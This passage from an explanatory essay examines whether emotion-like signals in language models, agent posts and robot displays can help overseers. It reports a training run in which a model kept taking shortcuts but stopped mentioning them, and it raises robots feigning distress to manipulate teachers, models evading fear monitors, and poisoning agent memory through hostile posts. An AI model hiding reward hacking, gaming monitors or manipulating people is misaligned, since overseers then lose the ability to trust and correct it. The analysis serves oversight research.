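Steering strength was similar each time, but the change in "desperate" was 100 times as large in Gemma-3 as in Llama. Jeong attributes most of the difference to the models' geometry, so it doesn't mean that Gemma-3 has stronger emotions. Gemma-3's activations point in almost the same direction whatever the input, with a similarity of 0.99 between unrelated factual sentences, compared with 0.69 for Llama. The units probably exaggerate the gap too. Jeong set the steering strength as a share of the length of each model's activations but recorded the effect in raw units, so a model with longer activations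 would automatically show a larger change.

An alarm level that suits one model would therefore be meaningless for another. Jeong tried a simple correction for geometry, but it made the models look even more different. An overseer could instead compare each reading with the same model's readings on ordinary work, and would have to repeat this after any further training.

As an independent check, Jeong ran the steered text through an emotion classifier, a program that labels the emotion in a text. The label shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases. On the 60 prepared passages, however, the label matched the intended emotion only 27 times. The classifier got 14 of 15 right for basic emotions such as fear and sadness, but only 13 of 45 for subtler ones, partly because it has only seven labels. None of them is "desperate", so the classifier can't help an overseer tell desperation from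 fear, although the two may lead a model to behave very differently.

### What a classifier calls fear

Reading an agent's text is much easier than reading its activations and does not require access to the model. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same classifier to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from its first weeks. The classifier labelled 42.6 per cent of the non-neutral English text as fear, more than any other emotion. The share fell to 25.3 per cent, behind joy, once they removed spam, stock replies and other text with little content.

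Dube and colleagues then had a language model sort about 210 of the "fearful" posts by what had prompted the label. The largest named group, 19.5 per cent, expressed existential worries such as losing one's memory. Another 13.8 per cent expressed uncertainty, and only 6.2 per cent concerned a concrete technical risk. The classifier had learned from human writing, in which tentative sentences often go with fear. Language models also write tentatively, but partly because their training encourages hedging.

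The classifier's emotion label matched the majority view of three researchers on 50.5 per cent of a sample of 200 posts. Its agreement with them was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other (0.46), so some of these posts may not express a clear emotion.

Much of the gloom came from the agents' instructions. The software that most of them run on puts an identity file near the start of every prompt, and the file's standard wording includes "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". A model that has just read this can easily produce a post about impermanence. Other instructions tell agents to be warm and welcoming, which makes the text more cheerful. An overseer who used the classifier to detect fear would mostly be measuring prompts and writing style. The classifier could flag a careful agent for writing "this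 step might fail" but would miss an agent that confidently deleted the wrong database. An overseer can test for this problem by rewriting the identity file and seeing whether the score changes when the agent's actions don't.

### Robots that show their fear

A designer can also give a robot an emotional display, so that people nearby can read its state without a log. Joost Broekens, one of the researchers behind Insight, defines joy as a positive temporal-difference error, distress as a negative one, hope as anticipated joy and fear as anticipated distress in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018). In *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (2021), Broekens and Chetouani argue that robots should express these states so that people can follow what the robots are learning.

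People seem able to recognise such fear. Dai (2019), in *Human perception of an adaptive agent's fear*, asked 237 people to judge several ways of calculating it. A method that looked further ahead seemed plausible to them, and they could understand the fear "when properly expressed". But a plausible display may not help anyone predict what the robot will do.

*The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) tested whether a robot's displays of emotion help people teach it. Sixty-one people each taught a small humanoid robot to match its eye colour to the words red, green and blue. One group's robot showed no emotion. Another group's showed hope, fear, joy and distress through poses and remarks such as "Oh no, it will go wrong", and a third group's also named the colour it hoped for or feared. The robots learned equally fast, and the people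 taught them in much the same way. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the one without emotion.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that on simple tasks such displays neither help nor hurt. This is a little too strong, because with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.9 standard deviations. They attribute the result partly to the task, which was easy to follow without any display and gave the teacher no occasion to intervene, since the teacher chose every colour. It was also unclear how a teacher should respond to a robot that feared green, since it had to learn green anyway. They recommend harder tasks in which the robot acts on its own and people can use its fear display to decide when to intervene.

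The display also left out some of the robot's predictions. Before each round, the robot predicted how its estimate would change for each colour the person might name, but it showed only the emotion for the largest change. If it predicted +0.5 for red and −0.4 for green, it would show hope and give no sign of the expected loss. A log of all three predictions would avoid this problem, though a person in the middle of a lesson probably wouldn't read it.

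In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020), 23 people used a joystick to rate a robot as it learned to point at balls in the right order. People began giving feedback about halfway through the pointing movement when the robot behaved mechanically, but before it pointed when it also showed emotion. The expressive robot looked at the ball it was about to choose, and the feedback began during that look. Matarese and Sciutti conclude that the gaze was enough to reveal the robot's intention. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the emotional face helped anyone predict the robot's choice.

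### When training changes the display

The faces of these robots follow a fixed rule, so training can't make them misleading, but a language model's expressions come from the same training as the rest of its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) warns about this in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

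Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The table shows what these changes would mean for a model that began with 100 shortcuts, assuming shortcuts increased as much as the signs did.

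| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the model had improved greatly, even though the number of hidden shortcuts quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so training against the reasoning probably caused the model to stop discussing them.

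The same thing could happen with fear. A developer who penalised frightened language might get a model that writes calmly while a fear-like state still affects what it does. Jeong reports a similar mismatch in Anthropic's experiments, where Claude could appear composed while its "desperate" representation was highly active.

But the comparison is limited, because shortcuts earned reward, so training reinforced them even as it removed the words that mentioned them. If a fear-like state doesn't improve the model's score, training might remove both the state and its expression. This may have happened to Gemma, whose internal signs of distress fell when Soligo and colleagues trained it to reply calmly to impossible puzzles. If fear helps a model earn reward, for example by helping it avoid mistakes that lower its score, training is more likely to keep the fear and hide its expression, and this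 is the kind of fear that matters most to an overseer.

A fall in an internal reading doesn't prove that the fear-like signal has weakened, because further training can change how a model represents an emotion, and a direction taken from the old model may no longer fit. An overseer should derive the direction again from the trained model and check that steering along it still has an effect. The overseer would also be wise to keep at least one reading out of training, because a model trained to lower its fear reading could learn to do so without changing the underlying signal.

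Rewarding a display can also distort it. Hilpert and colleagues warn that a robot could use signals of distress or satisfaction to manipulate its teacher into giving more feedback. If people pay more attention to a robot that looks frightened, and attention leads to reward, the robot may learn to look frightened when nothing is wrong.

### Emotion readings as alarms

Despite these problems, an internal reading could catch something a model's text doesn't show. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several versions of a text about someone taking Tylenol. The fear representation grew more active as the dose reached unsafe levels, which suggests that it tracked danger and not just frightened wording. Luo Lab concludes from this and the steering experiments that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring" could be useful for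 language models.

However, the danger in that text was to a person, and the model was not about to do anything harmful. The same alarm might go off when a pharmacist asks about overdoses or a novelist wants help with a murder scene. Luo Lab adds that the model tracks the emotions of different characters separately, so a monitor might be able to ignore emotions that belong to someone in a story. But it would have to do so very reliably, because dangerous tasks are rare.

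Suppose that 100 of a million tasks are dangerous, and that the alarm goes off in 90 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 1 per cent of the safe ones. By the formula in the first section, its d′ would be 3.6, compared with 1.5 for the unsteered building inspector. It would still produce about 10,000 false alarms for 90 real ones. Stopping the agent at every alarm would be intolerable, but running a closer check each time might be acceptable. If that check kept 90 per cent of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, people would have to review about 580 cases, of which 81 would be real. This assumes that the alarm and the closer check make unrelated mistakes, which might not be true if the closer check is done by another language model that flags the same stories as dangerous.

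Such a system would also miss harm that the model doesn't represent as dangerous. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy could delete it without raising the fear signal. Fear may suit monitoring for danger to users, but the blackmail experiments suggest that desperation would be a better warning of misconduct by the model. For either signal, developers should set the threshold on one set of recorded tasks and report hits and false alarms on another. They should also compare the results with those of a monitor that reads only the agent's text, since the internal signal is worth using only if it catches more.

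### Memories with fear attached

An agent that stores its experiences can bring an old fear into a new task, so an overseer has to check its memory as well as its present state. Moltbook agents keep their long-term memory in ordinary text files, which a person can open and read. But according to Dube and colleagues, the software shortens any file over 20,000 characters before passing it to the model, so the memory on disk may differ from the memory in use. The software also downloads new behavioural instructions from the Moltbook website every 30 minutes to four hours, which an audit of the stored files could miss.

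Planting a false memory is harder because the posts an agent reads disappear after the current session unless the agent writes something about them to a file. A hostile post can still influence the agent immediately, but the effect lasts only if the agent saves something about it. For example, an attacker might post a false story about agents that lost all their work after reporting errors to their operators. An agent that saved a summary might become reluctant to report errors, but a reviewer who read the file could at least find the summary and delete it.

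The emotional echo that Glover built for Gemma would be harder to audit because it stores both the situation and the emotion as lists of numbers. An attacker might be able to plant a fear just by getting the model to read a frightening story set in the right kind of place. Deleting the story would leave the stored emotion behind, and a reviewer who opened the record would see nothing suspicious.

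Overseers could require the agent to store each emotional memory with the text that produced it, the date and the source. They could also give the agent a fixed set of choices with and without a memory to see what that memory changes. Testing 1,000 memories one at a time is feasible, but two memories may together have an effect that neither has alone, and 1,000 memories form 499,500 pairs.

In a post that Dube and colleagues reproduce, an agent on Moltbook proposed something similar for the add-on programs that agents share. Each program would carry a record of who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it. The record could help an overseer trace a planted fear to its source, but it would not show whether a genuine experience had taught the agent to fear the wrong thing.
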